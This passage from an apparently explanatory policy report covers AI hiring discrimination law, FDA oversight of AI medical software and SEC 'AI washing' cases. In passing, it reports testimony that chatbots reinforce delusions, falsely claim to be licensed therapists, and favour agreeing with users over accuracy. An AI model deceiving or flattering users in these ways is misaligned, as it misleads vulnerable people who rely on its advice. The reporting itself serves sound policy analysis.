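| Small employer | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50% | If one place had gone to group B instead of group A, the ratio would be 80% |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 84% | The gap is 800 people, far too many to put down to chance |
| Lenient screen | 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 92% | The screen rejects group B five times as often |

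The guidelines allow for some of these problems. According to the EEOC's 2024 text, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. A recruiting drive can also distort the ratio by bringing in an unusual pool of applicants. If an employer has discouraged members of a group from applying, they will be missing from the calculation.

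For a tool that ranks people, the ratio also depends on how many of them the employer advances. Suppose a model's scores form a bell curve in each of two groups, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. An employer that sets a low cut-off might advance 84.1 percent of the higher-scoring group and 69.1 percent of the other, for a ratio of 82 percent. With a high cut-off, the same model might advance 15.9 and 6.7 percent, for a ratio of 42 percent. A vendor therefore cannot promise that its ranking tool satisfies the four-fifths rule without knowing how each customer will use it.

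Under the guidelines, the agencies generally do not examine a single stage of hiring if the whole process has no disparate impact. They could therefore miss a biased screening model if later interviews evened out the selection rates. Applicants whom the model rejected could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory stage.

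### iTutorGroup's age limits

The EEOC's best-known settlement over hiring software concerned alleged intentional discrimination, not disparate impact. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. HR Dive reported that one applicant, whom the software had rejected immediately, was offered an interview after she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information.

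The company denied the allegations but settled in 2023 for $365,000. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint alleged only that the software asked for dates of birth and applied a cut-off, although many news reports described this as an AI case. The EEOC did not need to compare selection rates or argue that the software used a proxy for age, because rejecting people for being 55 is disparate treatment.

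### Is Workday the employer's agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* is a much harder case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers. In 2023, he sued Workday, the software vendor, rather than the companies that rejected him.

Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC used this definition mainly to warn employers that they could be responsible for what their vendors did. Mobley used it to argue that the vendor itself was liable.

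In July 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). The court rejected his other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for its customers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But it found it plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

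The court decided only whether Mobley's allegations could proceed, not whether they were true. The ruling could still matter a lot to developers, who have mostly avoided the duties that older laws place on deployers. The theory should not extend to a company that sells spreadsheets, because its customers sort applicants themselves, but a vendor whose model recommends whom to reject is closer to a recruiter acting for the employer.

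On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, so other applicants aged 40 or over could receive notice of the case and join it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard at that stage a "low bar". The court thought Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

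Workday then argued in January 2026 that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact, citing decisions by two federal appeals courts that agree, HR Dive reported. A judge in the same California district had ruled in 2017 that applicants could bring such claims. The age claim was still in the case in November.

Judge Rita Lin issued another ruling on June 22, 2026, mostly against Workday. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to people who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).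 She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse separate class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

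The last argument points to a serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case, because nobody can calculate selection rates by age without knowing applicants' ages. Workday is less persuasive when it notes that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People who join such a lawsuit mostly did not get the job, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software had made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would also need to include the applicants who succeeded.

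Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software has a disparate impact.

### How federal agencies withdrew

Under President Biden, the EEOC supported Mobley's lawsuit. In January 2025, it removed its AI guidance from its website. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). According to a Justice Department press release, the order's stated objection was that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

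In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges (workers' signed complaints to the agency) that relied on disparate impact. The workers could still sue, but they lost an investigator who could demand an employer's records at no cost to them. Losing the investigator is a particular problem in AI cases because applicants often do not know that a model screened them.

The CFPB went further in credit when its July 2026 amendments removed Regulation B's long-standing "effects test," which was modeled on employment law and rested on the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rather than its wording. A lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race still breaks the law, but the CFPB no longer treats an unintended effect as a violation. A later director would have to write a new rule to restore the test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act itself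 allows disparate-impact claims, so fair-housing advocates challenging the amendments can still argue that it does.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The next month, the EEOC published a regulatory agenda that included rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. It planned to issue the final rule in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency sent a rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

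Two other plans would reduce the evidence available. The EEOC proposed in July to end the annual reports in which larger private employers count their workers by race, sex and job category. It also plans to stop requiring employers to keep the records needed to analyze their selection procedures by race and sex. The second change would matter more for hiring models, because calculating selection rates requires data on everyone who applied, and the annual reports cover only employees.

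In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with arrest or conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

### The administration's constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the statute's original text, which bans discrimination "because of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court read disparate-impact liability into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company in that case required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance.

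The opinion's main constitutional objection is that the threat of liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another. An employer that cannot cheaply prove that its requirement is necessary may find it easier to adjust the racial balance of the people it selects, as New Haven did when it discarded the firefighters' exam results. The Constitution generally bars the government from discriminating by race, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government also may not pressure private employers to do so. The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar results-based test in the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

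Because Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII in 1991, the Office of Legal Counsel proposes to read each one narrowly and does not conclude that all disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional. Plaintiffs would need strong proof that the specific practice caused the difference. An employer would only have to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. An alternative would have to work as well at no greater cost. The office also objects to the Uniform Guidelines' requirements for validation studies, which list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

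The opinion does not discuss AI, but its reading of the law would make most claims against hiring models very hard to win. If a model's scores had any plausible connection to job performance, the employer would probably win at the second step. An employer might also argue that the model is "convenient" because it sorts thousands of applications in minutes. Claims would mostly depend on whether plaintiffs could find an equally good alternative, and finding one usually requires access to the model and its data.

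The disagreement is about what disparate-impact law is for. The Office of Legal Counsel treats it as a way to expose hidden intent. On that view, it hardly applies to a model that nobody meant to be biased, unless the employer kept using the model after learning that an equally good and less discriminatory one was available.

### The reply

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the AI guidance, defends the older view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She stresses that the Court decided *Griggs* unanimously and that large majorities in both houses of Congress reaffirmed the doctrine in 1991. She writes that Title VII forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects people of every race and both sexes. She considers *Callais* a poor guide because it concerned a state that deliberately drew an election district by race,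 while the employment provisions are race-neutral.

Burrows also argues that the doctrine improves hiring. It led employers to drop arbitrary height and weight limits. In 2021, the EEOC obtained a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. An employer using an AI screening tool could make the same mistake with far more people.

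In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the lower courts found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held it liable anyway. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that those findings were doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be right, but the Court chose not to rest its decision on hidden intent.

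The 1991 amendment is a bigger obstacle for the administration. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made it easier for employers to defend themselves, and Congress responded by requiring employers to prove business necessity. Congress also told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for its strict standard on alternatives, although a 1988 opinion that four justices joined has similar language.

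Congress also banned the crudest kind of racial balancing in 1991, when it amended Title VII to bar employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer with a bad four-fifths ratio cannot lawfully add ten points to every Black applicant's score, but it can look for a better test. Some of the pressure that worries the Office of Legal Counsel remains, because an employer might choose between tests mainly by their racial results. But that pressure seems a better reason to simplify validation studies than to read "necessity" as "convenience".

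### What remains

The opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Title VII has not changed, and workers can still sue under it. Employers may even find some cases harder to defend without the Uniform Guidelines, because rescinding them would take away an accepted method of proving business necessity, as the National Law Review warns.

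The Office of Legal Counsel also left age discrimination out of its opinion, because age classifications are less constitutionally suspect than racial ones. The 15,000 people in the Workday collective are suing over age discrimination, so the administration's main constitutional argument does not apply to their claim.

In housing, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and no agency can overrule that decision. The tenant-screening lawsuit in which the Justice Department filed its 2023 argument was settled in 2024. SafeRent, the screening company, agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop giving landlords certain scores for applicants who use housing vouchers.

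Private lawsuits are an uneven substitute for federal enforcement. Mobley's case has gone on for more than three years without a ruling on whether the software discriminates. There have been few similar lawsuits, which experts told Reuters may be because applicants often do not know an employer used AI and because such cases are complicated, according to Claims Journal.

State officials can investigate without waiting for an applicant to find out why they were turned down or charged more. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. One of its models used the average default rate among former students of an applicant's college, so two people with the same income and payment record could get different results because of how other students had repaid their debts. The state alleged that this disadvantaged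 Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. It also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and to inaccurate adverse action notices.

Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and set up written procedures for overseeing them. As with the FTC's settlements, no judge ruled on the legal theory. Massachusetts had relied on its general consumer-protection law as well as federal credit law, so the change to Regulation B leaves part of the legal basis for a similar case. A general consumer-protection law is also harder for the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws to challenge than Colorado's act was, because it applies to every business and does not mention AI.

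## When does AI software count as a medical device?

Unlike the FTC, the CFPB and the EEOC, the FDA can keep an AI product off the market until its maker has shown that it works. The FDA has this power only if the product's intended use makes it a medical device and the device carries enough risk to need review.

### The definition and intended use

Under the 1938 act as amended, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. An article intended to affect the structure or function of the body also counts, unless it works mainly by chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) sets out the full definition, which mentions software only in its exclusions. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and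 is unrelated to disease.

The FDA first inferred a wearable's purpose from what it measures, then went back to relying mostly on what the maker claims. WHOOP sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure, which it presented as a wellness product. In a warning letter, the FDA told the company that the product was a device however it was marketed, because estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency revised its wellness guidance to allow these estimates if the maker intends them solely for wellness and the product does not prompt medical decisions, among other conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) said that the letter had a weak legal basis and that the new guidance "guts" it.

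### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and exempts most low-risk devices from review before sale. Makers of other devices generally use one of three routes to market.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device has the same intended use as the earlier one and is as safe and effective |
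| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | Safeguards such as testing and labeling rules give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Scientific evidence, normally from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective |

Once a device has passed through De Novo, later makers can use it as the comparison for a 510(k).

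By September 2026 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that about 76 percent were for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that when the list had 1,247 entries, 96 percent of them had come through the 510(k) route.

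A hospital can learn only a limited amount from the total because a high share of it is 510(k) clearances. A maker of software that marks suspicious spots on scans can often get clearance by comparing the marks with experts' readings of stored images. This comparison fairly tests whether the software finds the spots, but not whether patients live longer when doctors use it. IntuitionLabs also cites research in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* that described gaps in the evidence for listed devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence.

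### The exemption for software that advises doctors

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide on care, out of the device definition. The software must meet all four of these criteria, which the FDA interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
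2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A language model would not count as a medical device if it only found current guidelines for a patient's diagnosis, summarized the relevant parts for a doctor and linked to the originals. Software would count as one if it read heart rate, breathing and oxygen levels from bedside monitors and sounded an alarm when it predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

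| Criterion | Guideline summarizer | Sepsis predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Passes, because it works on text | Fails, because repeated monitor readings are a "pattern" |
| Medical information | Passes | Fails, because the FDA treats such a pattern as a different kind of input |
| Recommendations to a professional | Passes if it offers the doctor options | Fails, because an alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
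| Reviewable basis | Passes if it shows its sources and how they apply to the patient | Fails, because the doctor must act before there is time for review |

The sepsis company's software would still count as a device if it used ordinary test results from the patient's record instead of monitor signals. It would then meet the first two criteria for exclusion, but the FDA lists sepsis alarms based on patient records among its examples of devices because they support urgent decisions.

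Small changes could end the summarizer's exemption. If doctors could upload a phone picture of a rash for analysis, the model would be analyzing a medical image, even though a phone isn't medical equipment. The summarizer would fail the third criterion if the company opened it to patients.

The fourth criterion is hard for any language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they relied on and what information about the patient is missing. A link to a guideline lets a doctor check the model's summary against it, but doesn't show why the model used that guideline instead of another. A model that answered from its training, without retrieving any source, would give the doctor much less to check.

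The criterion also concerns what the software enables doctors to do, which busy doctors may not actually do. The FDA cites "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, as a reason for regulating tools used for urgent decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency's only citation for this bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The article's age is a fair complaint, but the FDA also gives a reason that does not depend on the article, which is that a doctor in an emergency has no time to study how the software reached its suggestion.

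### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, without asking for comments first, and issued a slightly corrected version on January 29. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list was a device. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

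The FDA took a similar approach to risk scores, which it had previously treated as devices. A program may now estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without being regulated as a device. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it. Developers have to guess where the line falls between those two examples. The law firm Covington notes that the agency also did not explain how to judge whether only one option is "clinically appropriate".

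Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than an exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that the FDA has chosen not to act against software that gives a single recommendation, but still thinks such software fails the third criterion, so the agency can withdraw the policy if it needs to. Cooley describes this software as potentially outside the device definition, which goes further than the guidance does.

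Lawyers and insurers disagree about how much changed. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says the rewrite "significantly relaxes" the rules, while Covington saw no fundamental shift toward deregulation and Cooley called the update incremental. The effect depends on the product. Nothing changed for the sepsis predictor, or for the imaging software that makes up most of the FDA's list. But the change is large for a company whose model reads a patient's record and names the one likely diagnosis, and for its patients, because the company may now be able to sell the model without showing the FDA any evidence. Language models are well suited to this work, although the guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one technique that a developer might have to describe.

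### Software that changes after the FDA has reviewed it

Device law is designed for fairly stable products. A maker that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to make a new submission to the FDA. This requirement suits a hip implant better than an AI model whose developer wants to retrain it every few months.

The FDA lets a device maker include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without returning for approval.

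Suppose the maker of the sepsis predictor plans to retrain it twice a year. Its plan requires each new version to catch at least 85 percent of sepsis cases and raise false alarms for no more than 10 percent of other patients when tested on data from hospitals that supplied no training data. Under the plan, the maker could release a version that catches 88 percent with false alarms for 9 percent, but not one that catches 93 percent with false alarms for 14 percent, even if some hospitals would prefer that version. The maker also could not use the plan to start selling the software for newborns if the FDA had reviewed it only for adults, because that would be a new intended use.

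The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The statute did not then expressly provide for approving future versions of a device. Congress amended it in December 2022 to do so, which gave the practice a secure legal basis.

A plan works best when the maker controls the changes and can predict them. If a company builds its device on another developer's language model, an update to that model can change the device without the company deciding to change it. The device's performance can also decline while the software stays the same, for example because a hospital begins to treat different patients.

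### Chatbots that give health advice

Within days of the January guidance, OpenAI opened a waitlist for ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their health data and ask about it. Anthropic announced features that let Claude summarize a user's medical history and explain test results (Reason, *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, 2026).

If a company offered a chatbot for diagnosing chest pain, the chatbot would be a device. The Cures Act exemption for decision support would not apply because it covers only software for professionals. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives such recommendations to patients meets the device definition. A company can try to stay outside the definition by offering a general assistant and telling users that it is not for diagnosis or treatment.

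A disclaimer helps but should not decide whether a product is a medical device, because the FDA can also consider advertising, design and other evidence of what the product is for. There is a good case that device law does not cover a general chatbot that happens to answer a question about a rash. The case is weaker for a feature built to interpret laboratory results. The FDA could use the reasoning in its WHOOP letter to argue that explaining an abnormal result is inherently associated with diagnosis, but it has since retreated from that reasoning for wearables. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. This seems to be at least partly a choice by the agency, which has announced no clear policy on health chatbots.

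The present approach also gives companies a reason not to test or advertise their products as treatments. A developer that tests its chatbot as a treatment for depression, and advertises it as one, needs the FDA's authorization, but one that sells a similar chatbot for companionship may not, even if many of its users are depressed. If the second developer makes a false health claim, the FTC can treat that as deception, but usually only after people have relied on the claim.

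Speakers at the FDA's November 2025 meeting disagreed about whether wellness and treatment can be kept separate. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, said that well-designed wellness products can remain low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, said that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Two university researchers, Agnew and Ong, presented evidence that general chatbots can reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm, and said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. It is unclear whether a false claim that a model generates in conversation would count as evidence of its maker's intent.

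Zuckerman's point is a serious problem for a law based on intended use. A maker can truthfully describe its product as a companion when it is sold, and a month later someone can be using it as their only therapist.

Some companies go beyond advice, such as Doctronic, which offers AI prescription refills for $4. The FDA has not moved to stop it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says this is largely because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. That explanation may be wrong, because the device definition depends on what a product is for, not on whether a doctor used to do the work. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

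### The FDA's steps on generative AI

In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a device that uses generative AI. A device from the company UpDoc may be a partial exception. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, it uses an AI voice agent to talk with patients, though only in a limited role.

The gap between authorized products and actual use is widest in mental health. In late 2025, the FDA counted fewer than twenty authorized digital mental-health devices, none of them using AI, while tens of thousands of mental-health apps were available. That November, the agency asked its advisory committee how to evaluate generative AI devices for psychiatric conditions. The committee's chair said the meeting would not focus on general-purpose chatbots, which set aside most of the products people were already using.

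The FDA then let some companies treat patients with devices it had not yet authorized. Its TEMPO pilot waives certain requirements for digital devices that serve patients in a Medicare payment program for chronic conditions. In return, the companies must collect and report data on how the devices perform. The FDA expects them to seek authorization eventually, and the waiver does not cover sales outside the program (FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*). The agency plans to admit up to 40 companies and had chosen four by August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

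One of the four companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic's patients are Medicare beneficiaries with clinically significant depression or anxiety. Limbic has published seven peer-reviewed papers, while Innolitics found that the other three companies had published little about how they studied their products.

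Data from the pilot may reveal harms that a small trial would miss, but they will be weaker evidence that the therapy works, because people often seek help when they feel worst and many improve anyway. A randomized trial accounts for this by comparing treated patients with similar people who did not get the treatment. Generative AI can be tested this way. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had strongly reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomized trial.

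### What premarket review needs

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a broader approach in a discussion paper, which it stressed was not even draft guidance. The agency proposed judging risk by how much the software does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. It would then test a generative device's competence somewhat as licensing bodies test a doctor's.

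The first part would be a benchmark, a standard set of questions or cases. The second would test the device in conditions closer to practice, perhaps by running it alongside doctors without affecting care or by having it talk with actors playing patients. Both parts seem necessary, because an exam designed for people may not test for some faults of language models. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the 2025 committee that the models had outscored physicians on licensing exams but also tended to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and failed to notice when a question had no possible answer.

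Testing also requires defining an acceptable answer. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that makers normally base the criteria for passing a test on the product's design requirements, and that the FDA did not explain how to write such requirements for software whose outputs vary. A nodule detector either finds a confirmed tumor or misses it, while a therapist can answer a grieving patient well in many ways.

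Testing for rare failures is expensive because it takes many trials. Suppose a therapy chatbot fails to recognize 1 in every 1,000 suicidal users. A test of 300 simulated crises would have about a 74 percent chance of finding no failures. The maker would need about 3,000 simulated crises without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, and an update to the model could make that result out of date.

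The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would help with models that change, but the agency would need staff to read the data and would have to be willing to withdraw a product that patients depend on. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could do this. Abrams wanted makers to address, before authorization, the risk that a model's behavior will change.

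Responsibility is also in dispute. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and it had not announced a policy or said whether its existing powers would be enough. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves that question open.

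Under the proposal, the FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it. The model's developer could send the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could cite that information in their applications with the developer's permission. Submitting it would be voluntary, but device makers might prefer a competitor's model if a developer refused.

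## What do securities laws require companies to say about AI?

The SEC can require a company to describe itself accurately to investors, and it can sue people who mislead investors or an investment adviser's clients. Unlike the FDA, it does not review whether a product is safe, and it cannot block a sale of shares merely because the company's business is dangerous.

### The antifraud rules and advisers' duties

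The antifraud rules apply to anyone who sells securities, including the founder of a private start-up. The main ones are Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They forbid false statements of material fact and statements that mislead by omitting a material fact. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts following *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) consider both its probability and its likely effect on the company, so even a small chance of a ruinous accident can be material.

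A company can usually stay silent about a subject without violating Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors who sue over an omitted fact under the rule's ban on misleading statements must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. This ban therefore poses little risk to a company that never mentions AI, but a company that promotes its AI must describe it accurately.

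Investment advisers owe their clients more, including disclosure of any conflicts of interest. The SEC's marketing rule also bars advisers from advertising a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it if the SEC asks. The SEC can win by showing that an adviser had no evidence for a claim, as the FTC can under its rule for consumer advertising.

### AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements over such claims with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. *The First Real Test*, an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, groups such cases with other technology frauds, including the one at Theranos, the blood-testing company. The table compares the two settlements with four later cases.

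| Who | Claim | What the SEC alleged or found | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (March 2024) | It used AI and its clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It had not built the AI it described | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false, and the firm lacked proper procedures for checking its marketing | $175,000 |
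| Rimar Capital (October 2024) | It traded automatically for clients using AI | It did not have the AI trading platform it described | $310,000 in penalties for the chief executive and a board member |
| Presto Automation (January 2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | It first used another company's technology, and its own version needed people for most orders | An order to stop, with no fine |
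| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate (April 2025) | Nate's shopping app completed purchases with AI, "without human intervention" | The automation rate was "effectively zero", and contractors placed the orders by hand | Pending, along with criminal charges |
| GenesisAI and its founder (August 2026) | Its AI marketplace had a customer waitlist and could earn $250 million by 2024 | There was no waitlist, and the forecasts had no reasonable basis | About $109,000 from the founder |

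The SEC could prove all of these claims false without examining how a model worked. It could show from Presto's own operations that people handled most of the orders. Saniger allegedly restricted access to a dashboard showing Nate's automation rate, and allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. Those facts would be just as damning if Nate had claimed to use a technology other than AI.

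GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). The SEC accused the company and its founder only of negligence, which is enough to violate part of Section 17(a), while Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness. Both settled without admitting the allegations.

In other 2026 cases, defendants allegedly used the promise of AI mainly to lure investors. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Nathan Fuller alleges that he raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors after promising, among other things, to trade crypto assets with AI bots. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports on a suit over a fake AI trading platform whose operators allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people by posing as advisers from well-known firms.

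Investors also sue on their own, and they filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023, according to figures that Quinn Emanuel cites. But they have to plead detailed facts before they can demand a company's documents. In March 2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm for the former chief executive of the AI education company iLearningEngines, announced that a judge had dismissed an investor suit alleging that the company reported false revenue. Three weeks later, federal prosecutors unsealed a ten-count indictment of the former chief executive and the former finance chief. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud.

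None of these cases tested a claim about how safely a real model behaves. If a developer told investors that its model almost never helped with weapons, the SEC would need the developer's test results and experts to interpret them, though internal emails might still prove a deliberate lie. Saniger's case could be the first AI-washing case to reach trial, which would show how a court handles disputed evidence about AI. He has pleaded not guilty, and both the civil and criminal cases were at an early stage in June 2026.

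### The proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023, the SEC tried to regulate what financial software does, not only what firms say about it. Suppose a brokerage earns money on every trade, and its model learns that customers trade more when they get alerts about volatile shares. The model then sends more alerts, and the brokerage profits even if the customers lose money. A broker must act in a customer's best interest when recommending a security, but an alert may not count as a recommendation.

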